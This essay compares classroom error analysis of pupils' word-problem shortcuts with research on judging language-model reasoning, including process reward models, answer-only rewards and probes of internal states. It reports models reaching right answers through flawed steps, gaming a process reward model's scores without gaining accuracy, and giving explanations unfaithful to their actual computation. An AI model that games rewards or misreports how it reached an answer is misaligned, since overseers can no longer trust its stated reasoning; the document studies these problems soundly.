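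Setting a new problem depends much less on memory, so it works about as well with a model as with a pupil. If the model explained that Bob's pile is 3 bigger than Alice's, it should answer 5 when Alice has 3 more than Bob. It's better to ask this in a new conversation. Otherwise the model continues from its earlier explanation and may compare the piles only because it has just written about them.

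The hint tests are also a check of this kind. A chain of thought that gives only chemical reasons for answer B implies that the model would choose B without the hint. In the 10,276 cases that Young examined, the model had given a different answer without the hint.

When a model is usually right, people may be able to predict its answers without using its explanation. Suppose someone reads a model's explanation and then correctly predicts 19 of its next 20 answers. If the model gets 19 out of 20 such problems right, someone who hadn't read the explanation could do as well by always predicting the correct answer. To test the explanation, the new problems must be ones on which different methods give different answers, as with pupils' subtraction bugs. An explanation is most useful if it lets someone correctly predict a mistake, as Benny's account of how he turned fractions into decimals did.

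An unfaithful explanation can also predict every answer correctly. A person who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would expect 95 for 36 + 59, which is what the model's two paths produce. Even an error might not reveal that the explanation is unfaithful. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a solver who combined the last digit 5 with a rough estimate of 88 instead of 92. The schoolbook explanation is good enough for somebody who only wants to know whether the next sum will be right. Lindsey and colleagues could tell that it was wrong only because they had looked inside the model.

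## Marking each step of a solution

A teacher can find out at which stage a pupil's solution went wrong, but can't trace the pupil's thinking the way Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's addition. In 1977 the Australian educator Anne Newman published a method for finding that stage. In Newman's account, a pupil has to get through five stages to solve a word problem: read the words, understand them, choose a calculation (which Newman called transformation), carry it out, and write the answer in an acceptable form. Ellerton and Clements (1992), in *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of "What Is Basic"*, list what an interviewer asks the pupil to do at each stage. The last column of the table shows how a pupil with a keyword rule might respond when told that Alice has 8 apples, 3 more than Bob, and asked how many Bob has.

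| Stage | The interviewer's request | The pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the question to me | Reads it correctly |
| Comprehension | Tell me what it is asking you to do | "Find how many Bob has" |
| Transformation | Tell me a method you can use | "It says more, so I add" |
| Calculation | Show me how you work it out | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Writing the answer | Write down your answer | 11 |

The interviewer records the first stage that fails, which here is transformation. This pupil added correctly, so more practice at adding wouldn't help. Another pupil could write the same line after misreading the sentence to mean that Bob has more, which would be a comprehension failure. The five requests may not distinguish the two pupils, since both would say they have to find how many apples Bob has. The interviewer would need to ask who has more.

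One of Ellerton and Clements's examples is hard to classify for a similar reason. An 11-year-old girl in Malaysia read that she had eaten a quarter of a pizza and her brother two thirds, and answered that together they had eaten all of it. The correct answer is 1/4 + 2/3 = 11/12. She knew the question asked for the total. When the interviewer offered her the four operations, she chose addition, but then tried to find the answer by drawing both shares on one circle. Ellerton and Clements call this a transformation error because she had no suitable strategy. Another marker could reasonably say that she chose the right operation and failed to carry it out.

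Newman interviewed 124 low-achieving sixth-graders and found that 47 percent of their errors came before the calculation stage. In five later studies in Papua New Guinea, India, Malaysia and Thailand, the combined figure was about 61 percent, although more than half of those errors came from the study in Papua New Guinea. The figure was about 15 percent among students in grades 10 and 11 in Melbourne.

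Pupils can be good at calculating and still have trouble choosing the right calculation. At an English-medium school in Delhi, 96 percent of fifth-graders solved 940 − 586 correctly, compared with 75 percent of Australian fifth-graders. Both groups also had to work out how many shells Aarthi has if Suniti has 5, which is 3 less than Aarthi. The answer is 8, but a pupil who subtracts on seeing "less" gets 2. Only 42 percent of the Delhi pupils got this right, compared with 73 percent of the Australians. Some of the difference may come from the language of the test.

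Newman's interview starts from a wrong answer, so it misses a pupil who adds because of the word "more" when adding happens to be correct. White reports in *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* that Ellerton and Clements closed this gap in 1997 by discussing every answer to 46 questions, including the correct ones, with pupils in grades 5 to 8. If a pupil gave a correct answer without adequate understanding, the researchers recorded the stage that had failed, as they would for a wrong answer.

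White also describes schools in New South Wales that put the five requests on classroom posters for pupils to work through on every problem. Unlike a keyword poster, such a poster prompts pupils to think about the question before they choose an operation. In one ten-week programme that used Newman's method, about 57 percent of 1,213 pupils moved up at least one stage. But the programme had no comparison group, and the schools had chosen pupils who were doing badly, some of whom would have improved anyway.

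### Labelling a model's first wrong step

People who mark a language model's solutions usually follow Newman's rule of looking for the first failure. Uesato and colleagues gave their markers a problem, a worked solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues' markers also stopped at the first bad step. They saw the correct answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method over another.

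Stopping at the first failure saves time but hides later ones. In 1978, Casey changed Newman's interview so that the interviewer helped the pupil past each failure and carried on. A pupil who adds because a problem contains the word "more" may also be unable to subtract, and only Casey's version would show this. Developers could likewise correct a model's bad step and let it continue.

The bigger difference is that Newman's interviewer can ask the pupil for a method, while the markers can only read what the model wrote, which may be just "8 + 3 = 11".

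Marking is also difficult. Lightman and colleagues hired only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 75 percent of trial questions. Uesato and colleagues threw out about a fifth of their data because markers disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous.

### From labels to a process reward model

To build a process reward model, developers have a language model write many solutions, with each step on a new line. People label the steps, and the developers train a second language model to predict those labels. The finished process reward model gives each step of a solution a probability of being correct.

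To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine these probabilities into one score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If a solution has three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, its score is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.342.

Others take the lowest probability, which here is 0.40. Multiplying the probabilities penalizes long solutions, because ten steps at 0.95 give a score of about 0.60, while two such steps give about 0.90. Taking the lowest avoids this, but a solution with one doubtful step scores the same as a solution with five equally doubtful steps.

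Developers can have a model write, say, 100 solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the model unchanged. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on word problems. They trained versions of one large language model on GSM8K in several ways. One version learned from those of its own solutions that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because it covers every step. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per test question, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. People checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct answers from each system.

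| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed reasoning among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
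| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on answers | 12.7 | 3.4 |

The systems in the first two rows gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one that had learned from final answers used flawed reasoning much more often. The figures for flawed reasoning are uncertain because the markers often disagreed. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 if both markers had to find a mistake and 31.7 if one was enough. For the 11.4 percent, the range is 4.8 to 18.0. The best earlier systems had 16.8 percent wrong answers and 14.0 percent flawed reasoning, and the system in the last row did much better on both.

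In one example, the problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then correctly multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, but the reason it gave was nonsense: "there are 2 days in a day".

A reward model trained only on final answers reduced flawed reasoning nearly as well as one trained on step labels. Its predictions even agreed with the step labels more often (85 percent) than with the answer labels it had trained on (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers, as is usual in mathematics. If a keyword rule works on most of the problems, wrong steps would often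 lead to right answers.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems from mathematics competitions and far more labels, about 800,000 for 75,000 solutions. They used reward models only to choose among the solutions a model wrote, not to retrain it. Their process reward model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. They also tried 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were too recent to be in the training data. With 100 attempts per question, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

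The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, and the model trained on step labels still did clearly better.

But they graded every chosen solution by its final answer, so their results show that marking steps is a good way to find right answers, but not how many of those answers came from sound reasoning. Their labels weren't well suited to that question either. To make the most of the markers' time, they mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, which had to contain a mistake somewhere. Only about 14 percent of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, so the process reward model can't have been trained on many examples of bad reasoning that led to one.

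### Scoring a step by where it leads

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to make them automatically. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a solver can reach the correct answer. They cut a solution off after the step they wanted to score, had a language model finish it several times, and counted how many of the continuations ended in the known answer:

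step score = (continuations that reach the known answer) / (all continuations).

They used eight continuations to make their training data. The table gives invented but plausible counts for the two apple problems, and Alice has 8 apples in both.

| Problem | First step | Continuations that reach the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has 3 more than Alice | "Bob's pile is 3 bigger" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
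| Bob has 3 more than Alice | "More means add" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Alice has 3 more than Bob | "Bob's pile is 3 smaller" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Alice has 3 more than Bob | "More means add" | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

When Bob has more, the keyword rule picks the right operation. The continuations then give 8 + 3 = 11, except for one that contains an error, and the keyword step scores as well as the sound step. The method is an answer check applied partway through the solution, so it can't detect an unjustified step that leads to the right answer.

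In the last row, the keyword rule gives the wrong operation and only two continuations recover by going back to the problem, so the step correctly gets a low score of 0.25. However, Shao and colleagues trained their process reward model on a simpler label that passes a step if at least one continuation reaches the answer, so "more means add" would pass here too.

More continuations make this worse. If a continuation has a 10 percent chance of recovering from a bad step, the chance that at least one of four recovers is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. With eight, it is 57 percent. Shao and colleagues saw this when they compared the automatic labels with their own labels for 160 steps. Agreement reached 86 percent with four continuations and fell as they added more. They found that labeling each step with the share of continuations that succeeded avoided this problem, but a process reward model trained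 on those labels did about as well as one trained on the original labels.

The score also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A weak model may fail to finish a hard problem from a good step. A model that has memorised the answer could reach it from almost any step, as seems to happen with Miracle Steps. Shao and colleagues found that the labels were better when the model had trained on the questions beforehand. That training probably helps the model finish good solutions, but it might also help it reach the right answer from bad ones.

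The automatic scores worked well as rewards. One small model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent with a reward for each step, compared with 81.8 percent when a reward model trained on final answers scored only the whole solution. Accuracy here again means the share of right answers.

Finding mistakes is a more direct test of a process reward model. ProcessBench tests whether the model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two process reward models built from the same small language model. The one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels scored 28.9. Their scores were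 fairly close on school word problems, at 68.2 and 62.5, but were 44.3 and 7.7 on the hardest problems.

### From the words to the operation

Suppose Alice has 8 apples, which is 3 more than Bob has, and a solution calculates Bob's total as "8 + 3 = 11". The arithmetic is correct, but the solution should have subtracted. A marker therefore has to check the choice of operation, which Newman calls the transformation, as well as the calculation.

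Programs can check calculations very reliably, so they are attractive as markers. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could pick out each claim and test it. They mainly used chess, where a strong chess program can check a claim such as "this move gives Black an 87 percent chance of winning". One small model learned the format from examples and then got further training in one of two ways.

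| Training | Best move found (%) | Average error in claimed chance of winning (points) | Picks the move it rated highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| Reward for the move | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Reward for the move and the claims | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |

Rewarding only the move made the model much better at chess but made its stated reasons much worse. When the reward also covered the claims, it played equally well and gave better reasons. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where rewarding only the answer raised accuracy but made the written arithmetic less correct and less consistent.

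In chess, the program has the whole position, so it can test a claim about the situation. On the word problems, the checks covered arithmetic and consistency, and a solution that consistently adds 3 to 8 would pass both. A program can check the relation between the piles only if it has a reliable record of that relation. Opedal and colleagues' problem generator would have such a record, because it sets who has more before it generates the sentences. A developer could use problems like theirs, require the model to state who has more, and compare its statement with the record. None of the published tests described here involved training a model this way.

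Kim and colleagues also mention work in which a proof checker tests a model's steps. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A proof that passes is correct, which is a much stronger guarantee than any process reward model can give. But somebody first has to translate the question into a formal statement. Let *a* be Alice's apples and *b* be Bob's. These two statements are both true, and a proof checker would accept a proof of either:

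- If *a* = 8 and *b* = *a* + 3, then *b* = 11.
- If *a* = 8 and *a* = *b* + 3, then *b* = 5.

Only the second matches the problem in which Alice has 3 more than Bob. A solver who turned "more" into a plus sign on Bob's side would get a valid proof of the first. It is just as easy to prove that a captain is 36 from the premises that there are 26 sheep and 10 goats and that the captain's age is the total number of these animals.

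This matters less in research mathematics, where a theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove. Experts can compare the statement with what they meant and let the checker verify the proof. In a school word problem, writing the correct statement is most of the work.

### Flawed solutions during training

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, explain with a short formula why rewarding answers can leave bad reasoning in place. Let α be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, and ε the chance that an unsound solution still reaches the right answer. If sound solutions always do, the average reward is

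α + ε(1 − α).

With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, the average reward is 0.68, and about 12 percent of the correct answers come from unsound solutions. Training could raise the average by making more solutions sound or by making unsound solutions more likely to reach the correct answer. If ε rises to 0.5 with α unchanged, the average reward rises to 0.80, and 25 percent of the correct answers come from unsound solutions. For a keyword rule on a worksheet where the keywords always work, ε is 1 and every solution gets full reward.

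Ye and colleagues collected 2,000 solutions from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Among the solutions with correct answers, Anthropic's Claude marked 26 percent as having flawed reasoning. In one problem, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the task is to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify it. The model began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. These pairs wouldn't balance even if all the coins were genuine, so the rest of its argument had no basis, but its answer of two weighings was correct.

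A remedy called PROF uses a process reward model to choose which solutions to train on. The model being trained writes more solutions than needed. Among those that reach the correct answer, PROF keeps the ones whose steps score highest, and it also keeps a similar number of incorrect solutions. The reward still depends only on the answer. In a test, discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66 percent of those with flawed steps.

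That result is less impressive than it sounds, because discarding half the solutions at random would remove about 50 percent of the flawed ones. Among the solutions PROF kept, the flawed share fell from 26 percent to about 18 percent (0.26 × 0.34 / 0.5), so most of the problem remains. About two thirds of the solutions with correct answers that it discarded were sound. Losing them does little harm when a model can write more, and Ye and colleagues report better answers and better reasoning after training.

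Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found that 20 to 40 percent of the solutions with correct answers from three models had flawed reasoning, as judged by another language model. They also argue that these flawed solutions are useful early in training. On problems that a model rarely solved, a larger share of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning, which suggests that it finds shortcuts before sound methods. When the researchers penalized flawed solutions as if the answers were wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate.

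The shortcuts persisted in an ordinary training run, even as the model's accuracy rose steadily. Throughout the run, about 30 percent of its solutions with correct answers were flawed.

Ding and colleagues therefore give a sound correct solution a reward of 1, a flawed correct one 0 and a wrong one −1. By the formula from the apple example, the push on a flawed solution then changes as the model improves:

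| Eight solutions to one problem | Average reward | Push on each flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 flawed | −0.75 | +1.73 |
| 1 wrong, 2 flawed, 5 sound | 0.50 | −0.71 |

At first, training encourages the shortcut because it gets a better reward than a wrong solution. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, training discourages the shortcut, without anyone having to decide when to switch. On "Bob has 3 more than Alice", solutions based on the situation described would then get a better reward than solutions based on the word "more", provided the judge notices the difference.

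Finding a good judge was harder. Many of the models Ding and colleagues tried were too critical and objected to trivial things like an unsimplified fraction. A judge can also correctly call a solution flawed without having found the flaw. So they trained their own judge to locate the first mistake, and gave it less reward the further off its answer was.

### The case for rewarding only the answer

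Most developers still reward only the answer, and they have good reasons. Checking an answer takes little work. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, people wrote 1 to 4 tokens per question to give an answer and hundreds to give a worked solution, for nearly the same accuracy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic checks let developers score huge numbers of solutions without a person reading each one. A learned judge can score more kinds of task, but its scores are only a substitute for what the developers want.

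In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model using a process reward model's scores directly as the reward. The scores rose while the number of correct answers stayed flat, because the model had learned to write steps that the process reward model favoured. Ye and colleagues explain that process reward models usually learn from a fixed set of solutions, so they misjudge the unfamiliar ones that a model produces as training changes it. Checking final answers against a key avoids this problem. More generally, rewarding a model's stated reasoning can change what it writes without changing how it reaches the answer.

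Checking the answer is also fair to solvers who use unusual methods, such as working out 63 − 29 as 40 − 6, or who correct their own mistakes. If a model writes "8 + 3 = 11, but then Bob would have more than Alice, so it must be 8 − 3 = 5", a marker who fails everything after the first wrong step would discourage the kind of checking that a situation model makes possible.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this kind of recovery by rewarding only correct answers. They started some of the training solutions with a deliberate mistake, which the model had to overcome to get the answer right. The trained model solved 24 of 100 test problems when the solution began with a mistake, compared with 19 for a model trained without the flawed solutions, and the two did equally well on ordinary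 problems. They also tried a judge that gave partial credit for steps. Accuracy was 31 percent with the judge and 34 percent with the plain answer check. Both differences could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that answer rewards can teach recovery.

The main weakness of answer rewards is that models often learn nothing from them on hard problems. If all the solutions to a problem are wrong, the model gets no training signal. A model that solves a problem one time in 20 will fail all of eight attempts about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). One of Agrawal and colleagues' models failed every attempt on 42 percent of the problems in one collection and 79 percent in a harder one. VeriGate relies on the answer check whenever it can and uses step scores only when every attempt has failed. Each step then gets credit for its own quality and that of the steps after it. Agrawal and colleagues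 report average accuracy gains of about 20 and 12 percent for two small models.

This is a sensible way to help a model that is stuck, but it can't catch a keyword rule that gives the right answer. When every solution to "Bob has 3 more than Alice" ends in 11, VeriGate treats the problem as solved and doesn't use the step scores. PROF and FAPO do compare correct solutions with each other, but they rely more on a fallible judge.

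Fan and colleagues trained a much better judge using only whether final answers were correct. They had a small language model examine each solution in writing, label each step, and predict whether the final answer was right. They rewarded the model only for that prediction. Since checking the steps helps predict whether the answer is right, the model got better at checking them. After training on just 3,200 solutions, its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 79.4, although the older o1-mini scored 87.9.

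Their analysis also predicts when this should fail. They measure information in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and show that

information about the steps ≥ *D* − *E* − *L*.

The left side is how much information the model's written examination contains about which steps are correct. *D* is how uncertain the outcome is before the examination, *E* is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and *L* is how uncertain the outcome would remain if it were known exactly which steps were correct. If the outcome starts as a coin toss and the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, *D* is 1 and *E* is about 0.47. If the correctness of the steps fully determines the outcome, *L* is 0 and the examination must contain at least 0.53 bits about them. If *L* is 0.6, the lower bound is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the examination contains any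 information about the steps.

A keyword rule that usually works makes *L* large, because a bad step is then weak evidence that the answer is wrong. A judge that objects to "more means add" and so predicts a wrong answer would lose its reward on every problem where adding is correct. Fan and colleagues' results for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many turns, fit the prediction. In those tasks a single step is less closely tied to final success, and the same training raised the model's accuracy at finding the first mistake only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent.

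## How far a language model can be compared to a pupil

A classroom method for catching shortcuts works on a language model only if the model resembles a pupil in the ways the method depends on. Written out, the argument from the classroom to the model has four premises:

1. Practice problems let shortcuts succeed.
2. Marking only the answer rewards the shortcuts that succeed.
3. Well-chosen problems, and evidence about how the solver worked, reveal the shortcuts.
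4. The solver doesn't adapt to the test.

If all four premises are true, a researcher can use the right problems to find out whether a good score comes from understanding. The premises are nearly true of a third-grader who adds whenever a problem says "more". The rule gives the right answers on the worksheets, the teacher checks only the answers, and the child won't study the researcher's problems between visits. For a language model, each premise needs some qualification.

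### Practice problems and marking

The best evidence that models get easy practice comes from a review by Strohmaier and colleagues. The 213 studies they reviewed used 84 collections of word problems, and the popular collections consist mostly of standard problems. The reviewers know of no large collection written for problems that require the solver to think about the real situation.

But a keyword rule can fail on a standard problem. "Alice has 8 apples. She has 3 more than Bob" is standard because 8 − 3 gives the right answer, but a pupil who sees "more" and adds gets it wrong. Problems in GSM8K, the most popular collection, take two to eight steps, and keywords worked on fewer than 10 percent of the multi-step problems in American state tests. A model couldn't do well on GSM8K by following keyword rules. The shortcut that would work there is to calculate without checking whether the question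 makes sense, because it nearly always does. So the review supports the first premise much better for mistakes like the captain's age than for mistakes with "more". For the latter, the best evidence is still the 15 consistent and 3 inconsistent comparisons that Opedal and colleagues found in three simpler collections.

The review also counts the problems that researchers use to test models, which may not be the ones that developers use to train them. Strohmaier and colleagues blur the distinction between testing and training when they suggest that automatic marking in such studies trains models to look for one specific answer. Marking a finished model's answers doesn't change its weights. But developers do reward matching answers during reinforcement learning, so the second premise is sound. The evidence for it comes from training experiments like the one by Ding and colleagues, in which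 about 30 percent of the solutions with correct answers remained flawed throughout training.

### Does writing one token at a time rule out a situation model?

Strohmaier and colleagues also argue that because a language model only ever picks one probable token after another, it goes directly from the text to the solution, without a situation model or an equation derived from one. On this view, a language model is like a pupil who always uses direct translation but is extraordinarily good at it, and most of the testing would be unnecessary. They accept that newer models check and revise their work much as people do, but they think there is still no situation model underneath.

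A language model's program uses the network's probabilities to pick one token at a time, but this doesn't show how the network calculates those probabilities. A pupil also writes an answer one digit at a time, and may have pictured the piles in the problem first.

A language model could complete a phrase as common as "three plus two is" without calculating, having only learned that "five" usually comes next. This is much less likely for the three-digit sums that Opedal and colleagues put into newly generated word problems, where GPT-3.5 Turbo answered immediately and got more than 99 percent right. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a model can't have seen most of them often enough to memorise the answers. Some method of calculating is a better explanation, and Lindsey and colleagues found such a method when they traced how another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36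 and 59.

Training on prediction may itself produce such methods. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) examined how clearly the correct digit of an answer stood out in four layers of a network at successive stages of training. It concludes that training a network to predict the next token accurately can organise its activity into something that works like a calculation procedure.

The argument from architecture also does not explain why the models' results differ. All five models that Strohmaier and colleagues tested generate text in this way, but they took the real situation into account in anywhere from 47 to 85 percent of contextual problems. The researchers' other explanation, that models have practised mostly on standard problems, fits better because training can differ between models.

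A stronger objection to the comparison is that a model trained on text learns about the world only second-hand. A child can learn that a balloon can't be divided by watching one pop, while the model has only descriptions of it, which could leave it with a poor understanding of some situations. But second-hand knowledge is sometimes enough. A pupil who has never been on a ship can still know that a captain's age has nothing to do with the number of sheep on board.

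### Looking inside for the situation

To check whether a network represents the situation in a text, researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to read one fact, such as which of two people has more apples, from the network's internal activity. If the probe works on new texts, the activity contains that fact in a form that is easy to extract.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early study with probes, used stories about beakers of liquid and a text adventure game. The probe got every fact about the situation right in 14.3 percent of cases for the beakers and 53.8 percent for the game. The measure is strict, since a single wrong fact makes the whole case count as wrong, but the results suggest that the models represented the situations incompletely.

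A probe can also mislead, because it is trained too and might learn to compute the fact instead of reading it from the model. Jin and Rinard (2024) address this in *Latent Causal Probing* by using an artificial world in which something moves around a grid, so they know exactly how the training text was produced. They report robust evidence that the language model had learned the concepts behind the text.

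Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, similarly trained a small model from scratch on generated word problems about such things as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. The harder set of problems had at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, far too many to memorise, and no pattern in the test had appeared in training. The training problems needed at most 21 operations, but the model solved about 80 percent of the hardest test problems, which needed up to 32.

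A probe of the model's internal state could predict which quantities a solution would need before the model had written any of it. Another probe could identify which quantities depended on which, even before the model had read the question and even for quantities the solution didn't need. Both probes did much worse on a network with random weights, so their accuracy came at least partly from what the model had learned.

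Some mistakes were visible in advance too. On one set of especially long problems, the model calculated 1,566 quantities that it didn't need, and the probe had already marked 76 percent of them as needed. These mistakes seem to come from a wrong plan rather than from slips made while writing, much as a pupil may set up the wrong equation and then calculate correctly.

This is good evidence for one part of a situation model, the relations between quantities. We can learn little from it about inconsistent wording, because each sentence in these problems defines one quantity in terms of others, as in "equals 12 more than the sum of", where "more" always means add. The researchers also left out the kind of everyday knowledge that the plank problem needs, and they don't claim that their results apply directly to large models.

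Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, studied an ordinary model, Meta's Llama-3 8B. They took a problem that needs 5 + 3 = 8 and another that needs 11 − 7 = 4. While the model worked on the subtraction problem, they replaced its activity at one layer with the activity from the addition problem. The effect depended on the layer:

| Layer copied from the addition problem | What it carried over | Answer that became more probable |
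|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | The operation | 11 + 7 = 18 |
| 15 or 16 | The operation and the numbers | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 18 | The finished calculation | 8 |

The model therefore selects an operation, brings in the numbers and calculates before it writes anything. The operation even transferred from problems with letters in place of numbers. When the researchers copied the model's activity for *x* − *y* into a problem that needs 5 + 3, the answer changed from 8 to 2.

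A pupil who relies on keywords also chooses an operation first and calculates afterwards. In the paper's example, "buys" signals addition and "eats" signals subtraction, so a network that matched verbs to operations could give the same result. A better test would be to copy the network's activity from "Alice has 3 more than Bob" when the question asks for Bob's number. If the model has understood the sentence, subtraction should carry over.

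Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that a model may represent a situation quite differently from a person. Their texts describe seven boxes, then put objects in, take them out or move them, and end with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". A person could picture the boxes and update that picture with each change. At the word before the answer, a probe correctly identified which box each mentioned object was in less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. But it correctly identified whether an object was in the box being asked about nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

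CodeLlama-13B, the model Tang and colleagues studied most closely, gathered the facts about one box once the text had made clear which box mattered, rather than keeping track of all seven as it read. When an object was removed from a box, a kind of tag suppressed the object's name for every box, not just the one it had left. This would probably cause errors if the text removed a jar from one box while another jar stayed in a different one. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several new kinds of failure and then confirmed them in the model's answers, which is much stronger evidence than explaining known failures afterwards.

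Whether this counts as a situation model depends on how complete the picture has to be. The apple problem requires only Alice's number, the difference and who has more, so a picture put together when the question arrives would be enough. The plank problem requires imagining the sawing, and nothing in these experiments shows a model doing that. Strohmaier and colleagues are wrong that the way models generate text settles the matter, but they could still be right about particular problems.

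### Being able to reason and reasoning on this problem

By 2026, language models were also producing new mathematics, including proofs of statements that had been open for decades. These results show that language models can reason mathematically, because nobody can find such a proof by matching words to operations, and a model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist.

Evidence that a language model can reason doesn't show how it worked out the price of seven bottles of olive oil. People who can reason don't always do so. The undergraduates tested by Lewis and Mayer understood subtraction, but some of them still added when they should have subtracted. A single correct answer can show that a solver has an ability, if no shortcut could have produced that answer. To show that the solver used the ability on a particular problem, a researcher needs evidence about that problem, such as the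 solver's answers to reworded versions of it.

Failures have the same limits as evidence. In June 2026, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, by Luca Avena, Gianmarco Bet and Bernardo Busoni, tested eight recent models in two versions each, with and without written reasoning. The average score was 96 percent on textbook probability exercises and 59 percent on exercises where the intuitive answer is wrong. Avena and colleagues acknowledge that models have contributed to research mathematics, but conclude that they aren't yet "genuine probabilistic reasoners". That conclusion is too general, because the best model got 84 percent of the counterintuitive exercises right, so it could evidently reason about probability. The scores show that models, like people, do this less reliably when the intuitive answer is wrong.

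### The same mistakes for different reasons

A model may make the same mistake as a child for a different reason. Opedal and colleagues tested language models for difficulties that children have at three stages of solving a problem: understanding the text, planning the solution and calculating. The gap in performance between problems with consistent and inconsistent wording belongs to the first stage.

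To test planning, Opedal and colleagues used the fact that young children find "Alice gave 3 apples to Bob" easier than "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice", even when both need the same subtraction. Children can solve the problem about giving by counting, but to compare two piles they have to match them up, which is harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering immediately, correctly solved 61.0 percent of the problems about giving and receiving but only 33.4 percent of the comparisons. The model doesn't count physical objects, so the children's explanation doesn't obviously apply to it. But the three public collections that the researchers examined contained an estimated 260 problems of the first kind and only 18 of the second, so the model may do worse on comparisons because it saw fewer of them in training.

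Models and children seem to differ at the calculation stage. Carrying or borrowing makes arithmetic harder for children because it adds a step and something to hold in working memory, but for models it made a significant difference in only one of Opedal and colleagues' 23 comparisons. The problems were paired so that both had the same correct answer but only one needed carrying or borrowing.

The training data could explain all three results. People prefer consistent wording and write many stories about giving and getting, but they have no reason to avoid sums that need carrying, and 45 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits add up to ten or more. The method that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku would also explain why carrying didn't make sums harder, because that method has no carrying step.

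The evidence is less clear than the count of one in 23 suggests. GPT-4 Turbo got 99.6 percent right both with and without carrying, which left almost no room for a difference. The four smallest Llama 2 models each did about 5 to 7 points worse on problems with carrying when they answered immediately. With written reasoning, two of them did about 5 points better on those problems. These differences could be noise or a small effect that the test was too weak to confirm.

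If children and models make the same mistake for different reasons, they may need different remedies. A child who finds comparisons hard might need to draw the two quantities, while a model might need more comparisons in its training data. The cause matters less for detecting the mistake, because a solver that answers 11 whenever it reads "8" and "3 more" will fail the same inconsistent problems whether it learned the habit from a classroom poster or from unbalanced training data.

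### What researchers can do with a model and not with a pupil

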